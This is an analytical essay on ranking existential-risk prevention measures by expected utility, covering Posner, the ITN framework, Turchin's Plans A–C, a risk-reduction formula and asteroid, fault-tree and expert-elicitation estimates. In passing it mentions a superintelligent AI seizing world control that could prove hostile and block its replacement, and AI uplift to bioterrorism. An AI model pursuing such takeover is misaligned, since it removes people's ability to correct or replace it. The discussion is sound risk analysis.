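# Estimating the expected utility of existential risk prevention measures: success, timeliness, opportunity cost and side risk

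## What is being estimated, and the terms it needs

Researchers, officials and private donors have proposed many measures (actions, projects or policies) to lower the chance that humanity dies out or that civilisation collapses for good. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Turchin, 2018) collects around 100 of them, from food stockpiles and refuges in old nuclear submarines to Mars colonies and a world government. No budget could fund them all, and some would interfere with others, so anyone with limited money and an unknown number of years to spend it has to decide which measure to support first. One way to decide is to estimate each measure's expected utility, which in this field usually means how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe per dollar spent.

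### Existential and global catastrophic risk

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. The second category includes a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds and a stable global regime that blocks technical progress for good.

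Global catastrophic risk is a wider and looser term that covers any risk of serious harm on a global scale, including harm from which humanity recovers. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed an estimated 3–6% of the world's population, but humanity recovered. A nuclear war that killed most people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors never rebuilt.

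A measure can therefore lower existential risk without preventing any disaster. Finding an asteroid early and deflecting it prevents a catastrophe, but a submarine refuge might let some people survive one. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store in the Norwegian Arctic with room for 2.5 billion seeds, could contribute to recovery by helping survivors farm again.

### Expected utility

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products.

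Suppose two measures cost the same. A food reserve has a 90% chance of working, and if it works it lowers the probability of extinction this century by 0.1 percentage points. A treaty has only a 5% chance of holding, but if it holds it lowers that probability by 4 points. The expected reduction is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 points for the reserve and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points for the treaty. By this measure the treaty is the better choice, even though it will probably fail. But the ranking reverses if the treaty's chance of holding is really 2%, which lowers its expected reduction to 0.08 points, or if the treaty costs three times as much as the reserve.

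We can compare the two measures in the example without specifying how bad extinction would be, because both concern the same catastrophe and its badness multiplies both sides of the comparison equally. This is why Turchin could propose measuring utility as the change in the total probability of global catastrophe per dollar. This does not work when one measure guards against extinction and another against a famine from which humanity would recover. Comparing those measures requires an estimate of how much worse extinction would be.

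Nobody can calculate these probabilities from a record of past extinctions. Bostrom used "probability" in its epistemic sense, meaning roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given present evidence. In this sense, an empty cave is still unsafe for a person who cannot tell whether a lion lives in it.

### Baseline risk, and what a measure takes off it

The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe over a chosen period if the measure is not taken. Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and added that they rely heavily on subjective judgement.

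At the upper figure of 20%, a measure that removes 1% of the risk lowers it to 19.8%. That is a relative reduction of 1% but a reduction of only 0.2 percentage points, so a reader who confuses the two will overestimate the measure's effect fivefold. Relative reductions can also make measures against small risks look more effective than they are. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review essay on catastrophic risks, reported that asteroids about 10 kilometres across, large enough to kill most or all people, strike every 50 to 100 million years. That is a chance of one or two in a million per century. A perfect defence would remove 100% of this risk but lower it by at most 0.0002 percentage points, a thousandth of the reduction from the 1% cut. The 100% figure is therefore no reason to buy asteroid defence, though it may still be worth buying if it is cheap enough.

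Analysts often state a risk per year rather than per century. The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year, provided that it has not happened already. If the hazard rate h stays constant, the probability of at least one occurrence in T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. For example, before the 2005 flood in New Orleans, the Army Corps of Engineers had put the annual probability of such a flood at 0.33%. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, pointed out that this implies a probability of almost 10% over thirty years (the formula gives 9.4%). By the same formula, a 20% risk over a century corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.22% a year.

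The constant rate is an assumption, and it is often a poor one outside astronomy. A technology that does not exist yet poses almost no hazard this year but may pose a large one later. The 20% risk could also fall entirely within the next two decades, at about 1.1% a year, in which case a refuge that opened in year 25 would be too late to reduce any of it.

The baseline is the risk that remains given what others are doing and will do, not the risk if nobody did anything. Asteroid surveys show how much this baseline can change, since each large object that astronomers track and find harmless slightly lowers the estimated risk. According to Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid detection*, a review by a large American grantmaker, NASA expected in 2003 that the risk in 2008 would average about 150 deaths a year. The National Research Council estimated 91 in 2010, and a 2012 presentation suggested 64,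 falling to 33 by 2030. (Parson gave 1,000 to 10,000 for all impacts together, so published baselines differ by a factor of seven or more even for the risk that is easiest to measure.) When Open Philanthropy reviewed the field, a non-profit was raising money for a detection satellite at an estimated $450 million. Judging that satellite against 150 deaths a year would credit it with work that earlier surveys had already done.

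A programme's average effect can differ from its marginal effect, which is the effect of the next dollar. Suppose a programme has spent $100 million and lowered a risk by 0.5 points, an average of 0.005 points per million. If the first half of the money bought 0.4 of those points because the managers did the easiest things first, the next million may buy only 0.001. A donor deciding today should use this marginal figure. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, described how Open Philanthropy applies this reasoning to its global health work, moving money towards whichever area offers more benefit from an additional dollar until the benefit is equal across areas. She expects diminishing returns in most causes, though not in all. Returns can increase when a project is useless until it is finished, as with a refuge that protects nobody until it has an air supply.

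### From Posner to Turchin

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) observed that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if human action can significantly change its probability. Posner was among the first to put this idea in monetary terms. His 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroid impacts, a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism.

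Posner's main tool was what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides society's annual spending on avoiding a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, and treats the result as the annual probability that would justify the spending. If the real probability is much higher, society spends too little. He took asteroid spending as $4 million a year. He valued the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, or $2 million per life. The implied probability is about 1 in 800 million, while the estimated probability of such a strike was about 1 in 250,000, some three thousand times higher.

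Parson found this conclusion persuasive but the method weak. Posner's ratio compares total spending with total loss, whereas the right level of spending depends on what additional spending would achieve. Let *E* be annual spending, *L* the loss, and *P* its probability, and suppose that each 1% increase in *E* lowers *P* by about *a*%. The sum of spending and expected loss is then smallest when *E*/*L* = *a* × *P*. Posner's rule omits *a*, so it is exact only when *a* = 1. If no available measure can reduce a risk, *a* is 0, and the right amount to spend is also 0, however large the loss would be.

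The objection could decide closer comparisons, but it hardly matters for asteroids because the gap is so wide. Spending $4 million would have been right only if a were about 1/3,000, which means that doubling the budget would cut the probability by 0.02 per cent. Posner's valuations are harder to defend. He cut the value of a life to $50,000 for risks below one in a million a year, so his extinction-level asteroid, at $600 trillion, costs a fifth as much as the smaller one that spares most of humanity. Parson rejected the adjustment and noted that the case for more spending is stronger without it.

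Officials have mostly not done such calculations. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, found that catastrophic risk in the United States was still managed largely without cost-benefit analysis, and blamed procedure more than method. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck saw a problem with the method itself. According to the American Economic Association's summary of their argument, each possible catastrophe is a background risk that changes how much people will pay to avoid the others, so assessing catastrophes one at a time can lead to errors.

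Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts, counting all future human lives among the benefits. Posner had not costed particular responses. Studies of climate change in 2016 and pandemics in 2017 used the same reasoning as Matheny, which Alexandrie and Eden call the long-run argument in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective*. Bostrom (2013) used it to make a general case for prioritising existential risk reduction. He argued that even a very small reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe has enormous expected value on many moral theories, because such a catastrophe would destroy the whole future. Under his rule of thumb, maxipok, altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding one.

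Grantmakers meanwhile needed something quicker than a full cost-effectiveness study. Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness scheme around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted it, as EA Forum's *ITN framework* recounts. In this version:

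- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

The intermediate units cancel, and the product is the good done per extra dollar, a marginal quantity. Suppose the problem is the 20% baseline risk, so that solving 1% of it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose also that each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem, and that the field spends $50 million a year, so that an extra million is a 2% increase. That million then lowers the risk by 0.2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.04 points. If the field already spent $500 million, the same million would lower it by 0.004 points. The scheme therefore suits problems with diminishing returns. According to the EA Forum, William MacAskill and two colleagues have since replaced neglectedness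 with a broader factor, leverage, to cover other problems.

Oehlsen treats the criteria as proxies to use when estimating cost-effectiveness directly is too difficult or error-prone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* reports two criticisms of them. Robert Wiblin says the boundaries between the criteria are vague, which leads people to count the same advantage twice. Michael Dickens says people use the criteria to choose interventions, though they are meant for choosing focus areas. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) applies the criteria to both causes and individual grants.

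The scheme has two larger gaps when used to compare measures against extinction. The first is that none of its terms contains a date. A refuge programme that solves 1% of the problem in year 25 scores the same as one that solves 1% in year 5, even if the whole hazard falls in the first twenty years. Users can correct for this by counting only what arrives in time as "solved", but they have to remember to do so. Contributors to the forum asked in 2023 and again in 2024 whether urgency should be a separate factor.

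The other gap is harm done by the measure itself. A user can again subtract this harm from "good done", but none of the questions requires it. A world government might score well on all three and still carry some chance of permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The neglectedness question may even favour harmful measures, since other funders sometimes avoid a project because they think it is dangerous. Turchin's 2018 proposal addresses both gaps explicitly. He would judge each measure by its probability of success, the chance that it is ready in time, its opportunity cost and the risk it creates.

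## Turchin's framework and how its factors combine into one number

Turchin sorted the measures before he proposed a way to compare them. He borrowed the idea of having a Plan B in case Plan A fails from nuclear safety engineering. For nuclear war, for example, Plan A is to prevent the war, Plan B is a missile shield and Plan C is civil shelters.

### Five groups of plans

For existential risk in general, Turchin arrived at five groups:

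- Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe. Its main versions are a much stronger United Nations, decentralised monitoring by citizens, a friendly superintelligent AI that takes control of the world, and a totalitarian world government that emerges from a war. (Turchin listed the world government for completeness and did not advocate it.)
- Plan B is to survive the catastrophe, through food stockpiles and other kinds of resilience, through colonies in space, or in refuges on Earth.
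- Plan C is to leave records of humanity, for instance on the Moon, in case a later civilisation finds them and can revive humans.
- Improbable plans, such as asking aliens for help, have almost no chance of success.
- Bad plans, such as depopulation or a deliberate small catastrophe to halt technical progress, would make a global catastrophe more likely.

Plans A, B and C act at different points in the chain of events. "Improbable" and "bad" are judgments of how well a measure would do, so applying these labels requires first estimating the measure's effects. Turchin's 2014 chart of the same subject, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, places world takeover and the early creation of AI under Plan A but marks both "bad plan?". Deciding whether they are bad plans requires estimating their side risk.

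Turchin recommended preparing all the plans at once but using them in order, starting with the one closest to the cause, because that leaves a chance to try the next one. He also claimed that this order matches the order of expected utility, because preventing a catastrophe is simpler and more likely to work than surviving it. His own climate example does not fit this claim well. Plan A is to cut carbon emissions, and Plan B is to remove carbon from the atmosphere. He thought Plan B might have the higher expected utility because it does not need unanimous agreement among many countries, but that choosing it would discourage efforts to cut emissions.

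In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg similarly divide defences into prevention, response and resilience. They multiply the probabilities of a risk getting past each layer, because it causes extinction only if it gets past all three. Suppose a risk has a 20% chance of starting a catastrophe, half of such catastrophes become global, and one in ten global catastrophes kills everyone. The probability of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1%. Halving any of the three numbers lowers it to 0.5%.

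Prevention therefore has no built-in advantage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advised asking which of the three probabilities the available money can halve the most times. A large asteroid strike, for example, would almost certainly cause global damage whatever anyone did, so they would spend on deflection and food security rather than on the response stage between them.

### Stages of a plan

Turchin also divided each plan into stages. People first have to understand the risk, then raise funds, promote the idea and build infrastructure. Low-technology defences come next, using existing means such as bans or video surveillance. Turchin dated these to 2025–2050, and high-technology defences, such as a worldwide AI system that monitors for threats, to 2050–2100. The final stage is a civilisation with an almost zero probability of global catastrophe.

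These stages matter because a project's costs and benefits can differ greatly between them. Turchin and Brian Green counted eight stages of submarine refuges, which would cost between $1 million and $100 billion and take 5 to 30 years to prepare. A simple version of a project starts protecting people sooner and takes less money from other projects, but new technology may make it obsolete. An advanced version could end most risks but may create new ones. It may also allow only one attempt. For example, if a superintelligent AI built to govern the world turned out to be hostile, it would stop anybody from building a replacement. "Submarine refuges" is therefore too broad a category to score without specifying the version.

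### Three factors or four

Turchin named all four of his factors in the abstract, but in the body of the paper he listed only success, opportunity cost and risk. Time moved to a second list, along with:

- price
- moral cost, meaning lives lost while people carry out the plan
- additional benefits, such as preventing smaller catastrophes
- proof, meaning how good the evidence is that the plan is needed and works

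He argued that everything on this second list affects whether decision-makers adopt a plan, so one could convert it all into a single probability of implementation.

It is a mistake to account for delay by lowering the probability of implementation. A long schedule may well discourage politicians, but a measure that comes too late fails even if everyone adopts it. If every government agrees to build a shield against some weapon, and the shield is ready in 2060 but the whole danger falls before 2050, the probability of implementation is 100% and the benefit is zero. The project may still have taken money from better measures, and the shield may still malfunction. Lowering the probability of implementation would shrink these harms along with the benefit, but the delay removes only the benefit.

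Turchin's unit of utility is the change in the probability of catastrophe per dollar, so price is counted twice if it also lowers the estimated chance of implementation. This may be justified, since expensive projects find fewer backers, but it has to be deliberate. Moral cost and additional benefits matter even when they don't influence anyone's support for a project, but a unit based only on the probability of catastrophe leaves them out.

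Implementation should be a separate factor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues pointed out that governments may never carry out a policy that would reduce a risk, because each has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

### Turchin's guesses

In his 2018 paper, Turchin gave numerical estimates only for whole groups of plans. He guessed that some version of Plan A has a 10% probability of success, Plan B 1% and Plan C below 0.01%. Each figure is the probability that the plan, once realised, prevents a global catastrophe, assuming that nobody has implemented any other plan and that a catastrophe is inevitable if no plans exist.

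The second condition sets the baseline risk at 100%, so the guesses are not reductions in the real probability of catastrophe. If the baseline is 20% and the same fractions hold, Plan A removes 2 percentage points, Plan B 0.2 and Plan C less than 0.002. The first condition matters when people pursue several plans together. If Plans A and B are both in place and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 10.9%. Plan B then adds 0.9 points to Plan A's 10, slightly less than the 1 point it would remove alone, because it helps only if Plan A fails.

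The guesses are rough, even for this field. Turchin showed no calculation behind them, and his definition suits only Plan A, since Plan B does not prevent a catastrophe and Plan C begins after everyone is dead. It is also unclear whether the 10% already allows for harm, because just before giving it he noted that collateral damage may make Plan A's total probability of success lower than expected. If the 10% includes that damage, subtracting a side risk from it counts the same harm twice.

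On these figures, Plan A is ten times as likely to work as Plan B, but Plan B still reduces more risk per dollar if it costs less than a tenth as much. Turchin wrote that Plan B could be more cost-effective in some situations. His guesses alone are therefore not enough to decide which plan to fund first.

### Combining the factors

Turchin gave no formula and did not score any individual plan on all his factors. The formula here is a reconstruction from his list, with time restored to a place of its own. It needs six inputs:

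- R, the baseline risk over the chosen period
- i, the implementation probability: the chance that people carry the measure out at all, once support for it begins
- t, timeliness: the share of the baseline risk that falls while the measure is in place, neither before it is ready nor after it is obsolete
- s, the success probability: the chance that the measure averts a catastrophe that occurs while it is in place
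- o, the part of opportunity cost that shows up as risk: the probability of catastrophe that the measure adds by weakening other measures
- c, the side risk: the probability that the measure itself causes a catastrophe

If people carry out the measure, the probability of catastrophe becomes

R1 = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − (R + o) × (1 − t × s))

and the net risk reduction is

i × (R − R1)

The innermost part is R + o, the baseline risk plus the risk the measure adds by blocking other measures. Turchin defined opportunity cost as the probability that other plans fail because of this one, giving the example of a ban on technology that would prevent space colonisation. Multiplying that probability by the risk the blocked plan would have removed gives o. If a treaty has a 25% chance of blocking a programme that would have cut the risk by 4 percentage points, o is 1 percentage point. Turchin expected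 few such conflicts early on, since most plans are compatible until the question of who holds power over the whole Earth arises.

The measure then removes a share t × s of this risk. If it is in place for 40% of the danger and averts half of the catastrophes that occur in that time, it removes 20% of the total risk. Subtracting the remaining risk from 1 gives the probability of surviving the ordinary dangers. Humanity must also survive the measure itself, which has a probability of 1 − c. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the probability of surviving both, and R1 is the probability of not surviving both. The factor i scales the result down for the chance that nobody ever carries out the measure.

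Multiplying survival probabilities is standard for independent risks. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) also multiplied them in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* to work out how to divide a budget among several existential risks. In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (0.09 × 0.4) rather than 3.2% (0.04 × 0.8).

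Most people don't readily see this. In the first experiment, Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, participants spread the money too evenly. They responded to how much each risk would fall per dollar, but gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

Elga concluded that presenting measures individually, with the risk reduction per dollar for each, is a poor way to choose among them, and suggested comparing whole budgets by the total risk that remains. Turchin's unit makes it easy to use the method Elga criticised. This does little harm when the risks are small, as Elga agreed in a discussion of the paper. For example, if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small gain against the first is worth only 10% more than the same gain against the second.

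Independence is a stronger assumption inside the formula, which uses it in several places. Multiplying by 1 − c is correct only if the side risk is no higher in worlds where the ordinary dangers are high. A world government, for instance, might be most likely to turn tyrannical in a world already close to war. For some measures, success and side risk are also closely linked. If someone builds an AI to take control of the world and it is not friendly, that failure may itself be the catastrophe, so s and c have to come from one estimate of whether the AI is friendly.

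Multiplying t by s assumes that the measure works equally well the whole time it is in place. It also treats s as an average over all the dangers in the baseline, though most measures work best against particular dangers. Turchin noted that space colonies protect well against asteroids but hardly at all against a dangerous AI that can travel along communication lines. If a refuge would save humanity in 60% of extinction-level pandemics but in no other catastrophe, and such pandemics make up 5% of the baseline risk, then s is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03.

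### Two invented measures

Suppose the baseline risk is 20% for the century, and a funder is considering two measures. The first is an ambitious international authority that would inspect dangerous research and could shut it down. It would cost $50 billion. The second is a modest refuge that would cost $5 billion. All the inputs are invented.

For the authority, let i = 0.5, t = 0.4, s = 0.5, o = 0.01 and c = 0.02. Weakening other measures raises the risk from 20% to 21%. The authority cuts this by a fifth, to 16.8%, so humanity has an 83.2% chance of surviving the ordinary dangers. Multiplying this by the 98% chance that the authority causes no catastrophe gives 81.5%, so R1 is about 18.5%. The authority therefore reduces the risk by 1.54 percentage points if governments set it up, or by 0.77 points after allowing for the 50% chance that they never do.

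(Simply adding the 2% side risk to the 16.8% would give 18.8% and a net reduction of only 0.6 points. Addition overstates the harm because it counts a catastrophe caused by the authority even in cases where another one would have happened anyway.)

If the refuge has i = 0.8, t = 0.9 and s = 0.03, with o and c both zero, it removes 2.7% of the baseline risk, or 0.54 percentage points. Multiplying by i reduces this to 0.43 points.

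The authority therefore lowers the risk by more in total, but the refuge is over five times as cost-effective, lowering the risk by about 0.086 percentage points per billion dollars, compared with 0.015 for the authority. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* uses the inverse measure, the cost of eliminating each 0.01% of extinction probability. If this means 0.01 percentage points, the refuge costs about $116 million per unit and the authority about $650 million.

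The refuge's fivefold advantage assumes that the funder pays the full price even if the project never goes ahead. If the funder pays only for a measure that is carried out, i cancels from the ratio and the advantage falls to about three and a half times. A funder with $50 billion also could not expect 4.3 points from ten refuges, because most of them would protect against the same events as the first.

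### Which inputs decide the result

The table gives the net risk reduction, in percentage points, when one input changes and the others stay the same. A negative number means the measure raises the risk.

| Change | Authority | Refuge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Baseline risk R is 10%, not 20% | −0.31 | 0.22 |
| Implementation probability i halves | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Timeliness t halves | −0.26 | 0.22 |
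| Success probability s halves | −0.26 | 0.22 |
| Success probability s doubles | 2.83 | 0.86 |
| Added risk o rises by 1 point | 0.38 | −0.35 |
| Side risk c rises by 1 point | 0.35 | −0.21 |

The authority's result is fragile because it is a small difference between larger numbers. The authority would lower the risk by 2 points without o and c, but those two harms cancel more than half of that reduction. Halving t or s cuts the benefit to 1 point while the harms stay almost the same, so the authority does more harm than good. Halving the baseline has a slightly worse effect, so the authority is worth having at the top of Bostrom's 10–20% range but harmful at the bottom.

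A one-point change in the side risk, c, affects the result more than a one-point change in any other factor. Each extra percentage point of c lowers the authority's result by about 0.42 points, so a side risk of 4% instead of 2% would make the authority harmful. The implementation probability affects the size of the result but can never change its sign, so a campaign to get the authority adopted is valuable only if the authority would do good once it exists, and harmful otherwise.

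That conclusion depends on failed attempts being harmless, as in the formula. Turchin warned that fighting between rivals for power over the whole Earth could start a world war, and this could happen even if none of them won. If a failed attempt to set up the authority raised the risk by 2 points, the expected result would change from a 0.77-point reduction to a 0.23-point increase.

The refuge's two harms are both estimated at zero, so its result is i × R × t × s, and halving any of these factors halves the result. Two of them can't rise much, since i is already 0.8 and t is 0.9. The success probability is the input most worth investigating, because an estimate of 6% instead of 3% would put the refuge ahead of the authority even before counting the cost. The two zero estimates are also questionable. Turchin thought submarine refuges pose no additional risk, and he may be right, but a side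 risk of half a percentage point would lower the refuge's result from 0.43 to 0.11 points.

Changing one input at a time can still mislead if the inputs are correlated. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model in 2023 that compares existential risk projects with other charitable work. Each run randomly draws whether a project succeeds, does nothing or backfires. The model's inputs are independent, and its developers warned that correlations they had left out might be decisive. They noted that the expected value of risk reduction could be massively negative if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest through space.

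A correlation between baseline risk and timeliness is easier to imagine. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) classifies ways of making AI safe worldwide and concludes that the choice among them depends on unknowns such as the speed of AI progress. Fast progress would raise the baseline risk and leave less time to set up an authority. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, with R at 30% and t at 0.2 if progress is fast, and R at 10% and t at 0.6 if it is slow. The averages are still 20% and 0.4, but the authority's expected reduction falls from 0.77 to 0.28 points. If the refuge opens early enough to keep its timeliness of 0.9 in both cases, it still removes 0.43 points, which makes it the better measure even for a funder who ignores cost.

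## Estimating the probability that a measure works

In the invented comparison above, the refuge ranks above the international authority if its success probability is 6% instead of 3%. Few real estimates are precise enough to distinguish those two figures. The best estimates come from physical models and surveys. Fault trees, which calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the probabilities of the steps leading to it, are usually less reliable, followed by expert judgment and then plain assumption. Most published calculations mix these methods and tend to use data for the baseline risk and a guess for the success probability.

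### Physical models and surveys

Estimates are best grounded for asteroids. Open Philanthropy called the risk "extremely quantifiable", unlike that of nuclear war. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids of each size exist, calculate the orbits of those they have found, and simulate how many more a new telescope would find by a given year. This gives the probability of spotting an asteroid on a collision course in time to act. People must then deflect it or get out of its way, so the probability of success is the probability of finding the asteroid in time multiplied by the probability that the response works. The evidence for the second probability is much weaker.

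Matheny had to assume it in his 2007 calculation. He took the probability of an extinction-level impact as one in a million per century, and priced a system to find and deflect such asteroids at $20 billion. He assumed that the system would halve the risk. If humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, extinction would cost 1.6 × 10^16 life-years. The expected saving is then

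0.000001 × 0.5 × 1.6 × 10^16 = 8 billion life-years

at $2.50 each.

The one-in-a-million figure is based on the record of past impacts, but nothing comparable supports the 50% probability of success. AI Impacts reused the 50% in 2016, while noting that current technology may be unable to deflect an asteroid large enough to cause extinction. If the probability of success were 5%, Matheny's cost estimate would be $25 per life-year.

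Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated Matheny's estimate and applied it to the surveys that astronomers had already carried out. His formula is

cost per life saved = cost ÷ (P × D × A)

where P is the probability of an impact in the next century, D is the number of lives it would cost, and A is the chance that early detection averts the damage. For P he used the risk as it looked before the surveys, because their value lay in what they might have found.

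The surveys had cost about $600 million and tracked over 95% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. For asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres, Newberry put P at 1 in 5,000 and D at 1.9 billion, a quarter of the expected world population. With A at 1 in 20, the surveys saved 19,000 lives in expectation, or about $31,600 per life. For larger asteroids, he put P at 1 in 1.5 million and assumed an impact would have a 1% chance of ending a future of 10^14 lives, which gave about $18,000 per life.

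Newberry called the 1 in 20 a placeholder. He thought the evidence too poor for a precise figure and was wary of information hazards, the harm that spreading true information can cause. But the cost per life saved depends heavily on this figure. With A at 5%, surveys for the smaller asteroids cost $31,600 per life, nine times the $3,500 that Newberry gave for the most effective charities. If A were 50%, as in Matheny's calculation, the surveys would cost about $3,200 per life, slightly less than those charities.

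His figures for future surveys omit A. He estimated the remaining risk from asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres at 1 in 120,000 per century, or about 16,000 expected deaths. If $1.2 billion would complete the search, the cost is $75,000 per life saved, but this assumes that finding an asteroid is enough to stop it. Including the 1 in 20 factor raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life saved, and for the largest asteroids from $1,800 to about $36,000.

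Nobody had tried to deflect an asteroid when Newberry wrote. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into one about 160 metres wide and changed its orbit, which makes deflection more credible for asteroids of that size. But a 10-kilometre asteroid of the same density is about 240,000 times as massive, so A is still close to a guess in the extinction case.

The estimates are better for smaller asteroids. In *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, published in *Management Science*, Asa Palley and four colleagues examined two telescopes. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile was estimated to cost $700 million to build and operate, and NEO Surveyor, a space telescope, would cost another $800 million. Palley's team mapped the possible courses of events in a decision tree with more than 200 branches, each with its own probability.

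According to the Darden School of Business, where Palley teaches, Rubin is worth its cost if a human life is worth more than $1.18 million, and adding NEO Surveyor is worth the cost if a life is worth more than $3 million. The second threshold is presumably higher because Rubin would already have found many of the same asteroids. American road safety regulators value a life at about $14.2 million, so by their standard both telescopes are worth their cost.

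The study also found that asteroids of 140 metres or less pose a greater combined threat than those of 500 metres or more. There are an estimated 150,000 of the smaller asteroids, and astronomers have located almost none. One of these could destroy a city but not humanity, so the firmest estimates of success are for disasters far short of extinction. Even for these asteroids, success depends on warning time. Palley said that with less than a year's notice, people could not do much to prevent an impact.

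### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a catastrophe and works backwards to the failures that could produce it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, and the nuclear industry later adopted it. If a step requires several independent failures, the analyst multiplies their probabilities (an AND gate). If any one of them is enough, the analyst calculates the probability that none happens and subtracts it from 1 (an OR gate). To estimate the effect of a measure, the analyst changes the failure probabilities it would lower and recalculates the probability of the catastrophe.

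The following example uses invented figures for nuclear war caused by a false alarm. In a given year, a sensor fault has a 3% chance of producing a serious false alarm and an operator's mistake has a 2% chance. The probability of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 4.9%. War follows only if officers fail to recognise the alarm as false (5%) and leaders then order a launch (10%). The annual probability of war by this route is 0.049 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.025%. Better sensors that cut the chance of a sensor fault from 3% to 1% would reduce the probability of an alarm to 3%. The probability of war by this route would then fall by about 40%, which is the sensors' success probability against this route.

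The calculation assumes that officers and leaders fail independently, but both are more likely to fail in a crisis. Suppose the world is in crisis a tenth of the time. During a crisis, officers miss a false alarm 32% of the time and leaders launch 55% of the time. At other times the figures are 2% and 5%. The averages are still 5% and 10%, but the probability of war is 3.7 times as high as it would be if the failures were independent.

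Using average reliability can also make a measure look better than it is. A second team of officers, as reliable as the first, misses 5% of false alarms on average, so it seems to remove 95% of the risk. The estimate falls to 69% when the analyst accounts for crises, which make both teams less reliable at the same time.

A fault tree also omits any failure that its builders did not think of. Reactor engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and past accidents have shown them branches they had missed. Nobody has such records for the collapse of civilisation, so most inputs have to come from judgment.

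*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives an example of a stepwise estimate in such a case. Its author converted the results of tests of AI systems into an annual risk, using a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of the operational side of an attack also finds a significant effect. The annual probability that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the author equated to about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

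Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the GovAI estimates and gave similar median ranges, though everyone was highly uncertain. The steps still involve guesswork, but a critic can dispute one input and recalculate the rest.

### Asking experts

Elicitation means asking people for the probability directly. Researchers can ask for the risk with and without the measure, then calculate the success probability as 1 − (risk with the measure ÷ risk without it).

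In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, and 1.5% if AI models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Participants also forecast how various safeguards would change the risk.

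Those safeguards that only stop AI models from helping attackers can at best bring the risk back down from the median of 1.5% to the median of 0.3%, a success probability of 80%. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could in principle do better, because it also hinders attackers who don't use AI.

According to *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report by the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 researchers about the chance that dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. Respondents put the chance at 12% with efforts to reduce the risk and above 20% without them. These estimates imply a success probability of at least 40%, but for all the efforts together, so they are little help in choosing among them.

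Calculating the probability of success from median risk estimates can also be misleading. Suppose one forecaster thinks a safeguard would cut a risk from 1% to 0.2%, another from 2% to 1.8%, and a third from 10% to 1%. The median risk falls from 2% to 1%, which suggests a success probability of 50%. But the forecasters' individual success probabilities are 80%, 10% and 90%, with a median of 80%. Researchers should calculate each forecaster's success probability before combining the answers.

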